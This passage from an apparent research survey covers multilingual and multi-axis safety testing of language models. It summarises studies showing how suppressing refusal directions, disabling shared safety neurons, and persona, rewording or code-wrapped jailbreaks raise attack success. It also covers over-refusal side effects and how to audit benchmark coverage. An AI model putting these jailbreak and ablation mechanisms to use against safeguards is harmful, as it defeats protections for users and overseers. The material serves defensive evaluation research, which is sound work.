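| Transfer: train a classifier on one axis and test it on another | It does about as well as a classifier trained on the second axis | It does little better than chance |
| Intervention: strengthen or suppress one axis's direction | Refusals change on every axis | Refusals change on that axis only |

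The third test can be misleading because refusing takes several steps. The model has to interpret the request, detect the harm and then decline. Two shifts could disrupt different earlier steps while refusals under both still depend on the last one. Changing that last step would then alter refusals on both axes and suggest a single mechanism, even though the failures began at different steps.

### Languages

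The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. Suppressing a direction fitted in English, German, Chinese or Thai nearly eliminated refusals in every language where the model had been safe.

These directions describe refusals that work, because the researchers first removed harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. To explain the failures, they measured how well activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two clearly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Their view is that weaker separation leaves languages other than English more exposed, and the scores on Llama-3.1-8B only partly fit it. Separation was weaker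 in German (0.22) than in English (0.50). But it was stronger in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model refused few harmful requests in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining refusal an intervention removed:

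Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, and a negative value means that refusals increased. The table gives Δ, partly calculated from the published rates.

| Direction fitted in | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
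| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| *Refused before the intervention* | *95%* | *75%* | *12%* | *8%* |

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian. The values for Bashkir and Tajik requests are also unstable, because so few refusals remained that a small change in their number has a large effect on Δ.

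Strengthening a direction avoids this problem, because a model that rarely refuses can still refuse much more often. With the English direction strengthened, the share of harmful requests that Qwen did not refuse fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian. This suggests that the refusal step can operate in all three languages, but it doesn't show that the model detects harm in them, because the same change can make a model refuse harmless requests.

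Poor comprehension could explain much of the difference between languages. Ivanova counts confused replies as compliance, and a direction fitted on prompts that the model barely understands would be weak anyway. The similarity between languages also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova fitted the English direction, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01, which on its own might suggest that the two languages had nothing in common, but the directions agreed more at layers 35 to 40.

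In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced chains of individual neurons instead of fitting a single direction. They found neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, and linked those that act together in neighboring layers. They then kept only the links that English shares with each of nine other languages. The table shows average attack success in the nine languages on two sets of translated requests, before and after the researchers disabled these shared links or an equal number of random ones.

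| Model and test set | Unchanged | Random links disabled | Shared links disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

This is good causal evidence that refusals in different languages depend on some of the same components. Random links are a weak comparison, though, because most neurons have little to do with refusal. Disabling an equal number of refusal links that only one language uses would better show whether the shared links are special.

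The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, disabling all of a language's safety links raised attack success on AdvBench-x to 82.7%, but disabling only the shared subset raised it further. The effects of disabling links evidently aren't additive, so we can't use these figures to work out what fraction of a model's safety is common to several languages.

### Registering harm and refusing

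*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting markers that follow a request, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

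Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction usually left it at no. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "no" counts as a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply bring out refusal-like words, depending on the context. If so, the unchanged "no" is weak evidence about the model's judgment. The switch to "yes" is better evidence, because a tendency to produce refusal words would have pushed the answer toward "no".

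A shift can therefore cause a failure at either step. In some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A classifier built on the harmfulness signal correctly labeled 75% of the persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, correctly labeled 17.8%.

The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. If each axis's direction is fitted on different requests, the directions may therefore differ only because the requests cover different topics.

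Some multilingual failures also occur after a model has recognized the risk. In *ACTR*, Zhang and colleagues gave two reasoning models requests in six languages, but replaced each model's written reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the same request in English. This better reasoning hardly changed average attack success, which went from 16.1% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% on Gemma4-12B.

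In the models' ordinary replies, though, this explains only some of the harmful answers. On MultiJail in Nepali, 27.6% of Qwen's replies were harmful, but only 6.7% of all replies combined safe reasoning with a harmful answer. In roughly three-quarters of the harmful replies, the reasoning was already unsafe. Failures on a single axis, in this case language, can therefore begin either in the reasoning or in the answer.

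### Several kinds of change in one model

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing several axes together. They fitted harmfulness and refusal directions on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak against both directions. One kind uses a persona (framing), one rewords the request, and one presents it as code, which changes the task wrapper and partly hides the text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, measured just before the model replies.

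| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona | High | Suppressed |
| Rewording | Below that of harmless prompts | High |
| Code | About the same as harmless prompts | About the same as harmless prompts |

This looks like three different failures. The pattern was less clear on Qwen2.5-7B, where code again resembled harmless prompts but personas and rewordings both had moderate to high signals along both directions. The number of mechanisms may therefore depend on the model. Chua and colleagues found some of the same relationships between their directions in five model families, but that comparison did not show where the three kinds of jailbreak fall in the other three.

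In the rewording row, Llama answered the prompts even though its refusal signal was high, so a tester who looked only at that signal would have wrongly expected refusals. The code row is ambiguous. Both directions came from ordinary prose, and even harmless code differs from prose, so a low score could reflect the format rather than a failure to detect harm. The harmfulness signal rose to a moderate level while Llama was writing its replies to the code prompts, which suggests that the model had partly recognized the harm by then.

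Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. Average attack success across four kinds of jailbreak fell by more than three quarters on both models. On Qwen, attack success fell from 74.8% to 14.0% for rewordings but was still 34.0% for code. These results suggest a partly shared mechanism, but the training also included examples of refusals, which could have produced some of the improvement without changing the link between the directions.

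Results for modality also suggest partial sharing. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions fitted on text also make models safer with images and video, although the benefit varies by model and layer. The method also caused over-refusal, because activations for pictures differ from those for text even when the picture is harmless. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the change in activations from adding an image had a positive cosine with the text refusal direction in all 15 cases tested, which shows some overlap but not how much. Comparisons of activations therefore need the blank-picture condition, just as comparisons of refusal rates do.

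*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025; originally titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*) tested 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. It also measured how similarly each pair of models represents 10,000 harmless prompts, by comparing which prompts each model places close together. When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers increased both their similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks. The study compared representations between models, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks that use Hindi and jailbreaks that use role play exploit the same weakness within a single model.

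### What a classifier may be reading

A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can transfer between axes for reasons unrelated to harm. Zhang and colleagues withdrew a result of this kind in their study of encoded prompts. They had fitted a harm direction on the plain versions of their harmful and harmless requests, then used it to score the encoded versions. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on all four models, which seemed to show that the models still represented harmfulness even though it no longer predicted which requests they refused.

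The encoded prompts were versions of the same requests used to fit the direction. The formula for r shows why this matters. Each harmful request x contributes h(x)/n to r, so the score of its encoded version T(x) includes the term

(1/n) h(x) · h(T(x))

If the model can decode the text, h(x) and h(T(x)) are similar, so this term is large and positive. For a harmless request, the corresponding term is negative. Each request therefore pushes its own encoded version toward the right label, even if the direction contains no general information about harm.

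When Zhang and colleagues scored only requests they had left out of the fitting, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. At equal training size, the AUROC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher for requests used in the fitting. The harmful requests were longer, averaging 86.0 characters compared with 73.8 for the harmless ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654, which is higher than the direction achieved on held-out requests for at least one model.

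Standard checks did not catch the error. A related probe had passed a permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, on 14 of 15 encodings. Only two encodings passed a stricter check, which compared the results with those on encodings the model couldn't read. Even the stricter check misses the leak from repeated requests, because an unreadable version of a request has activations unlike those of the original, so the leak is weakest in the encodings used as the baseline.

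The corrected scores were lower than the direction's scores on new plain requests. This could mean the encoding weakens the model's representation of harm, but Zhang and colleagues don't conclude this from 100 requests per group. So it is unknown whether these models lose the information or fail to use it.

Vocabulary can also mislead probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy on later versions of a model, but on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier probes for truth failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

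Probes can also transfer well because the task is easier than the tester intended. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect one of six types of prompt injection and tested each probe on the other types. The loss was usually 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the probes transferred well. A probe trained on all six types did much better, at 0.03 to 0.04. This design would suit the five axes, but these probes only had to distinguish clean inputs from inputs with a planted instruction, which they could do by detecting the extra instruction without detecting any harm.

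Failed transfer is equally ambiguous. The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues missed attacks in long inputs because they diluted the useful signal, which was mostly still present in the activations.

### Comparing the axes fairly

A better test would include a plain version of each harmful request and its harmless match, plus one version of each for every axis. All versions of a request would be used either for fitting or for testing. If they were split between the two, the matched design that makes behavioral comparisons fair would reproduce the error in the withdrawn analysis. The harmful and harmless prompts should also have similar lengths and shared vocabulary, and each version needs the usual comprehension check.

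The tester would then measure harmfulness and refusal separately at several layers, and strengthen each direction in turn. Strengthening the harmfulness direction should restore refusals where the model had not represented the request as harmful. It should have less effect where the harm signal was already high and the refusal step had failed. The tester would also need to run the same tests on harmless requests, to see whether the intervention helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more.

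None of these studies runs such a test on all five axes. Their results are consistent with several axes sharing a refusal step and failures beginning at different points before it. Similar refusal directions are therefore not enough reason to drop an axis from testing, since a model can use the same direction across languages and still refuse in one language and comply in another.

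## Counting coverage

If testers keep all five axes, they have far more combinations than they can run, so a claim that a test "covers" a scheme needs a definition. Three measures are useful:

- Level coverage is the share of levels that appear in at least one test.
- Pair coverage is the share of pairs of levels from different axes, such as Hindi with speech, that appear together in at least one test.
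- Cell coverage is the share of cells, or full combinations, that the tester runs.

If axis i has nᵢ levels, the totals are

levels = Σ nᵢ, pairs = Σ nᵢnⱼ (for i < j), cells = Π nᵢ

where Σ means adding the terms and Π means multiplying them.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester chooses these levels for the hiring request and others like it.

| Axis | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | English, Spanish, Swahili, Hindi, Hindi in Latin letters, a cipher | 6 |
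| Framing | None, claimed approval, role play, past tense, technical wording | 5 |
| Conversational context | None, long document, neutral dialogue, related dialogue | 4 |
| Task wrapper | Answer, summarize, complete code, fill a form, call a tool | 5 |
| Modality | Typed text, text in an image, speech | 3 |

The scheme has 23 levels, 209 pairs and 1,800 cells. A "test" here means one cell, which the tester would normally run on many harmful requests.

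The simplest design starts from the plain request and changes one axis at a time. It takes 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 19 tests and includes every level. The plain test contains 10 pairs. Each of the 18 changed levels appears with the plain levels of the other four axes, which adds 72 pairs, for 82 in total. All 127 missing pairs combine two changes, such as Hindi with role play, so this design can't detect any interaction between axes.

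Covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because surface form and framing alone make 6 × 5 = 30 pairs and each test contains only one of them. Thirty tests are enough. The first 25 combine five of the surface forms, numbered a = 0 to 4, with the five framings, numbered b = 0 to 4. In each test, the remainders of a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b after division by 5 determine the task wrapper, context and modality, respectively. If an axis has fewer than five levels, the spare remainders can be assigned to any of them. The other five tests use the sixth surface form and together include every level of the other axes.

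| Design | Tests | Levels | Pairs | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request only | 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.06% |
| One axis at a time | 19 | 100% | 39% | 1% |
| Every pair | 30 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Every cell | 1,800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Level coverage is a weak claim on its own. A tester who changed all the axes at once could include every level in six tests, but those tests would cover at most 60 of the 209 pairs.

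### Covering arrays

Software testers call a set of tests like these 30 a covering array. Each row is a test, and each column is a factor, here an axis. An array has strength t if any t columns contain every combination of their levels at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four factors of three levels each, where 10 tests cover every pair of levels from any two factors. Testing every combination of all four factors would take 81 tests.

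The method assumes that combinations of only a few factors can trigger most failures. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs could reveal more than 90% of software failures. According to *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology holds that four to six factors are enough to trigger any failure.

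Results from train-control software are less encouraging. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4 caught on average 52%, 57% and 60% of the faults researchers inserted. Inserted faults may differ from real ones, and the researchers don't regard the result as conclusive. They also suggest that tests that account for the system's state and timing might catch more. Some of the missed faults may therefore have depended on a factor outside the array, and increasing the array's strength would not have caught them.

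The number of tests rises quickly with strength. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that arrays of strength 4 to 6 come close to exhaustive testing in some cases. In the worked example, strength 3 needs at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 tests, strength 4 at least 600, and strength 5 all 1,800. With so few axes, most of the reduction in tests comes from covering only pairs.

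Researchers have applied the idea to machine learning. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues on combinatorial testing for deep learning systems. The work on autonomous vehicles used a covering array for settings with a few discrete values and a search for continuous settings. Safety tests of language models seem to use covering arrays rarely, if at all. Lumen-bench runs every combination of its levels, FAR.AI draws most of its combinations at random, and MLCommons assigns each attack to a single category.

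Ordinary software with a bug usually fails every time it meets the triggering combination, but a language model may fail on only some requests or some attempts. For systems whose behavior varies, *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) describes arrays that include every combination several times. If a pair of levels causes failure on 2% of requests, a tester needs about 150 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running 150 requests in each of the 30 cells would take 4,500 replies, compared with 270,000 for all 1,800 cells.

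A covering array also doesn't show which pair caused a failure, since each test contains ten pairs. A reasonable plan is to run both designs, which takes at most 49 tests. The 19 one-axis tests estimate the separate effects, and the 30 pair tests can reveal unexpected failures. The tester can then run the four-cell comparison on any suspicious pair.

### Sampling a very large space

FAR.AI's scheme is too large for any of these designs to come close to covering every cell. Its 21 augmentations can each be on or off, which alone would give 2²¹ settings, or about 2.1 million. After removing invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million distinct prompt designs. They ran 1,500, less than 0.0015% of the total.

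The precision of a random sample depends on how many combinations the tester draws and hardly at all on the size of the space, so testing such a small share is not a flaw in itself. The 1,000 random combinations give a fair estimate of the average over the space but much less information about rare failures. In a space of 100 million, the earlier upper bound of about 0.3% for universal jailbreaks still allows about 300,000 working combinations.

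Random sampling also covers many pairs without special design. If each augmentation is on half the time, any two appear together in about 250 of the 1,000 prompts. Pairs of a core strategy and a transform are rarer, so they are more likely to be missed. Each of the 23 core strategies appears about 43 times. If the 17 transforms and "no transform" are equally likely, the chance that a given strategy never appears with a given transform is (17/18)⁴³, or about 9%.

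### Impossible, excluded and empty cells

Some of the 1,800 cells in the worked example can't exist. Speech has no written characters, so it can't be paired with Hindi in Latin letters or with the cipher. Ruling out these two pairs removes 2 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 200 cells, which leaves 207 pairs and 1,600 cells. The tester should leave impossible cells out of the total, because no test could include them.

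The tester also has to rebuild the array, because deleting a test that contains an impossible pair removes its other pairs too, and some of them may appear in no other test. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* is about building small test sets under such restrictions. In this example, 30 tests are still enough if the tester replaces speech with another modality in the affected tests.

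An excluded cell is different because a tester could run it but has decided not to, as with FAR.AI's limit of one transform per prompt. The reason for excluding a cell could stop applying as models improve, so excluded cells should stay in the total or at least be counted separately.

An empty cell in a survey is also weak evidence that a combination can't occur, because it may only mean that nobody has published an example. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques. Five of the 24 cells contained no attack type, including the cell for stealing information through instructions planted in outside material. Yet the paper's own audit found that two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test exactly that combination.

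### Variants within a category

A test can include a category but omit most of the mechanisms within it. The MLCommons benchmark addresses this by sorting mechanisms into tiers. MLCommons uses Tier 1 for published results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion.

In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories of the MLCommons tree. They left one attack out of the results because the automatic evaluator could not handle it, and its category has no published result. Each attack belongs to one of 17 lowest-level categories, so the same benchmark supports several coverage figures:

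| Unit | Attacks implemented | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Lowest-level categories | At most 12 of 17 (71%) | At most 11 of 17 (65%) |

Maple and colleagues claim only category-level coverage, which is accurate for the attacks they implemented. Authorized auditors can check the exact lowest-level figure, but outsiders can't, because MLCommons keeps the list of attacks private to stop developers from tuning their models to it.

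The choice of variant affects the result as well as the coverage. For each attack, the team tried a range of published settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. A category's score therefore describes a strong version of one or a few attacks, not a typical member of the category. It isn't a worst case either, since other settings may be stronger against other models.

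A benchmark can count as covering a cell even if it tests few of the attack types in that cell. Iyer and colleagues credit HarmBench with covering four cells of their grid, two of them only partially. Those four cells contain 364 specific attack types, and HarmBench uses 18 attack methods. Even if every method matched a different type, HarmBench would cover about 5% of them.

Testers can reduce this problem by drawing several variants of each level, such as ten role-play stories by different writers. If the model passes on all ten, it could still fail on up to 26% of such stories (95% upper bound, assuming random draws). That is a large margin, but a single story would give almost no information about the others.

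### How categories and weights change the average

Even when the replies stay the same, the scheme can change the headline result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in each of five languages, 2% in each of four ciphers and 40% under each of five persuasion styles. The overall rate is a weighted average,

rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is its weight.

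| How the conditions count | Languages | Ciphers | Persuasion | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 conditions equally | 36% | 29% | 36% | 18.4% |
| Three families equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17.3% |
| Languages and ciphers merged, two families equally | 28% | 22% | 50% | 23.2% |
| By use, with invented shares | 90% | 1% | 9% | 12.6% |

The choice can also reverse a ranking. A second model that fails 18% of the time in every condition looks slightly safer than this one if all conditions are weighted equally, but slightly less safe if the three families are weighted equally.

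Adding conditions can make a model look safer too. If the tester adds four more ciphers on which the model also fails 2% of the time, perhaps because it can't read them, the average over conditions falls from 18.4% to 14.8%. The test then covers more levels and gives a lower failure rate, although the model hasn't changed. The MLCommons average has a mild form of this problem. Its 11 attacks contribute about equally, so a category with two attacks counts twice as much as a category with one.

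Weighting by use suits a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will receive harmful answers. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, where the 40% rate under persuasion is more relevant than any average because people with harmful aims can choose whichever form works. Weighting by risk would also count the severity of harm, but the estimates are uncertain, so a tester should publish the weights and the unweighted rates with the result.

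Coverage also depends on how cells are weighted. If 95% of requests to an assistant are plain typed English, testing only that cell covers 95% of use. Iyer and colleagues found that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells in their taxonomy, or 25%. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises the figure to about 80%. They prefer the 25% figure because weighting by attack types treats research attention as a measure of importance. That objection is fair, but counting cells equally is also a judgment, since it gives a cell with two known attack types the same weight as one with 125.

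Dividing the categories more finely could raise the 25% figure, although the researchers argue that it could only fall. The benchmarks cover two of the four cells in the column for instructions planted in outside material. If someone split that column in two, and the benchmarks covered both halves of each of those two cells, the figure would rise to 8 of 28, or 29%. The researchers' broader point still holds, because none of the benchmarks tests attacks that aim to disrupt a service, and that row would stay empty however the techniques were merged or split.

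### What a coverage claim should state

Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for purchasing, release decisions or regulation must state what it leaves uncovered. For a test built on shift axes, the claim should give:

1. The scheme and its version, with every level on every axis. Coverage is always relative to this list, and an axis that is missing from it doesn't lower any of the percentages.
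2. Level, pair and cell coverage as counts as well as percentages, since "30 of 1,600" is harder to misread than "2%".
3. The impossible cells and, separately, the excluded ones, with reasons.
4. How the tester chose the cells: one axis at a time, by covering array, at random or by expert judgment.
5. The number of requests, attempts and variants in each cell, and whether the tester selected the variants for their success.
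6. The weights behind any average, along with the rate for each condition.

For the worked example, a tester might report that the test covers all 23 levels and all 207 possible pairs with 30 cells, chosen by covering array from 1,600 possible cells. Each cell has 150 harmful requests with one attempt each, and each framing has three versions that the tester wrote before seeing any replies. The tester should add that the design doesn't aim to cover combinations of three or more changes. Thirty cells can contain at most 300 of the scheme's more than 900 triples of levels.

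## Finding the axes a study leaves out

To find axes that are missing from a tester's list, a reader has to compare what a study ran with what it claims.

### An audit in four steps

1. **Find the claim and the scope statement.** Copy the sentence that says what the evaluation measures, then search the whole paper for exclusions, which may be scattered. Maple and colleagues exclude multilingual attacks from version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark in their introduction, but their later list of out-of-scope attacks doesn't mention languages.

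2. **List the levels that ran, model by model.** Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, tested 15 models on harmful tasks that need tools. In one condition they used an option that forces the model to call a tool. They had no such option for six of the models, so their results chart repeats those models' scores from ordinary requests.

3. **Give each axis a status.** An axis is *varied* if the same request appears at several levels, *mixed* if several levels appear but on different requests, and *fixed* if there is only one level. Only a varied axis lets a reader separate the effect of the form from the effect of the request.

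4. **Compare the statuses with the claim.** Words like "comprehensive" often refer to the range of harms. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-SafetyBench*, use the word for a benchmark with 349 simulated environments, eight categories of risk and ten ways for an agent to fail. None of these is a shift axis.

### Ten evaluations

The table applies the audit to ten evaluations, four of them new here. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, introduced XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated four agent benchmarks into 11 languages, and the table covers only the security benchmark, which has 400 tasks. LinguaSafe has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, according to *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026). *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) pairs questions in several languages with pictures.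 A dash means the descriptions used for that row don't determine the value. The MLCommons row shows only the design because version 0.7 was released without model scores.

| Evaluation | Surface form | Framing | Conversational context | Task wrapper | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Varied: six languages, four encodings, wording | Varied: role play, persuasion | Fixed: one message, with examples added to encoded prompts | Fixed: written reply | Fixed: text |
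| MLCommons 0.7 | Varied: spelling, wording, encodings, all in English | Varied: personas, scenes | Fixed: one message | Varied: reassembly of fragments, but no tools | Fixed: text |
| AgentHarm | Fixed: English | Varied: with and without one jailbreak template | Varied: system prompt, on three models; no follow-up from the user | Mostly fixed: tool calls, plus a separate chat comparison | Fixed: text |
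| Agent-SafetyBench | Fixed: English | Mixed: jailbreak templates in one risk category | Mixed: earlier dialogue in some cases | Mixed: tool calls or written replies | Fixed: text |
| XSafety | Varied: ten languages | Mixed: role play and other "instruction attacks" | Fixed: one message | Mixed: open and multiple-choice answers | Fixed: text |
| LinguaSafe | 12 languages | No social pressure as a factor | – | Fixed: written reply | Fixed: text |
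| Lingua-SafetyBench | Varied: language | – | – | Fixed: question about a picture | Photos and pictures of text; no text-only version |
| MAPS, security tasks | Varied: 12 languages for the user's task; attack text unchanged | Fixed for each task | Fixed: same tools and documents, mainly in English | Fixed: tool calls | Fixed: text |
| Lumen-bench | Varied: five languages | Varied: six pressure conditions | Varied: two system prompts; no follow-up from the user | Fixed: tool calls | Fixed: text |
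| Boiling the Frog | Not varied | Mixed: deadlines and superiors' orders in some chains | Mixed: risky request at different turns | Fixed: file edits | Fixed: text |

The mixed entries are easy to misread as varied. Agent-SafetyBench has 200 cases that combine questions from an older dataset with jailbreak templates, all in the one risk category that involves no tools. A low score in that category could be due to the templates, the lack of tools, or the questions themselves.

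XSafety has a similar limit. Each of its six "instruction attacks", including role play, has its own 200 prompts, so a reader can't compare a role-play request with a plain version of the same request. Its language comparison is stronger, but translators could adjust a sentence when the original wouldn't be harmful in the local culture, so some prompts may differ in more than language. The study tested Llama 2 in only eight of the ten languages.

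MAPS translates the user's task but not the attack text. The results therefore apply to cases such as a Hindi speaker whose agent meets an untranslated attack, and they don't show how the agent would handle the same attack in Hindi.

The table also suggests a gap that readers could not find from any single paper, since none of the ten evaluations, as described here, varies both the language and the number of turns. One of Lumen-bench's pressure sentences appeals to earlier cooperation, but the conversation has no earlier turn. None of the ten evaluations covers a manager who works up to asking for the hiring filter over ten messages in Hindi.

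The same steps work for the safety section of a developer's system card, where a reader should look for the language, number of turns and reasoning setting used to measure each published rate.

### Checking the comparison tables

Many papers include a table that sets the new benchmark beside earlier ones. These tables are a convenient place to start an audit, but they contain errors and differences in definition. The table by Bonás and colleagues gives XSafety ten models, whereas Wang, Tu and colleagues report testing four. (Ten is the number of languages.)

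In AgentHarm, the user sends one message and the agent then works through several steps alone. Bisconti and colleagues tick AgentHarm as multi-turn in their table, explaining in the caption that they count such runs as multi-turn. Andriushchenko and colleagues list the absence of multi-turn attacks among AgentHarm's limitations. Both papers are right by their own definitions, but the tick would mislead a reader looking for tests with follow-up messages from the user.

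The choice of columns in the comparison tables is a bigger problem. Bonás and colleagues compare benchmarks on tool calls, languages and social pressure, but not on turns or images. Bisconti and colleagues compare them on turns and environments, but not on languages. In each table, the new benchmark is the only one with every feature, and the axes it lacks don't appear. An audit therefore needs a list of axes from outside the paper.

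Reading a study can show that an axis is missing, but not whether the omission matters. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) runs experiments on three agent benchmarks, including AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench. It generates new test cases, adds safety rules to the agent's system prompt one after another, and measures the share of cases that still end unsafely. The paper found no earlier work that directly evaluated whether a test set was complete. The method searches for unsafe patterns of interaction, so it would reveal that language or modality is a missing axis only if the generated cases happened to vary it.

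### Harmless prompts in transformed form

A study can vary an axis well but leave out the harmless prompts needed to calculate the harm gap. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked how common this omission is in work on transformed prompts, such as ciphers, translations and ASCII art. They read eleven attack papers and two widely used over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Use of harmless prompts | Attack papers | Over-refusal benchmarks |
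|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Plain form only | 0 | 2 |
| Transformed, but scored only for ability | 1 | 0 |
| Transformed, with a rate of refusals or false alarms | 1 | 0 |

*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, is the paper that scored only for ability. They applied every attack to one harmless prompt to check that the model could still answer, and noticed that one model refused it under some attacks. One prompt is too few to estimate a refusal rate. None of the later attack papers in the sample used this control.

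Only Handa and colleagues reported a rate. They rewrote 50 harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, then encoded them with five ciphers. On GPT-OSS-20B, a grader wrongly flagged as many as 40% as unsafe with one cipher. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, this result has no matching plain-text rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 40% comes from the cipher and how much from the vocabulary.

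Studies seem to leave out harmless encoded prompts because researchers who study over-refusal use plain prompts and researchers who study encodings use harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues see the same gap in a 2026 study that tested prompt filters against encoded attacks but calibrated them on ordinary text.

This check is good evidence that the control is uncommon, but 1 in 11 isn't an estimate for the whole field. The papers came from one curated collection of 419, and the text extraction could have missed a rate that appeared only in a chart. The main text and the supplement also differ slightly on which papers the researchers checked. The researchers at first misclassified the paper by Handa and colleagues because they had looked at only one of its two experiments, a mistake that anyone auditing a paper for missing conditions could make.

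### Candidates outside the five axes

An audit based on five axes can miss a sixth. A type of shift needs its own axis if it changes the prompt and a tester can vary it while holding the other five constant. Changes to the model's settings or the software around it need recording too, but they aren't shift axes in the sense used here.

Output format is the first candidate for a missing axis. A user can ask for the same content as a paragraph, a table or a structured file. Xie and colleagues say that SORRY-Bench captures diverse formatting, but none of its 20 rewritings changes the requested layout. The closest test in the ten evaluations is AgentHarm's forced tool call, where the request stays the same but the reply must take a particular form. Refusals fell on most of the models that had the option, so the form of the reply can matter. But a forced call also changes what the model does,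 and a request for a structured file is much like the "fill a form" wrapper. Output format therefore fits best as an extra value under task wrapper.

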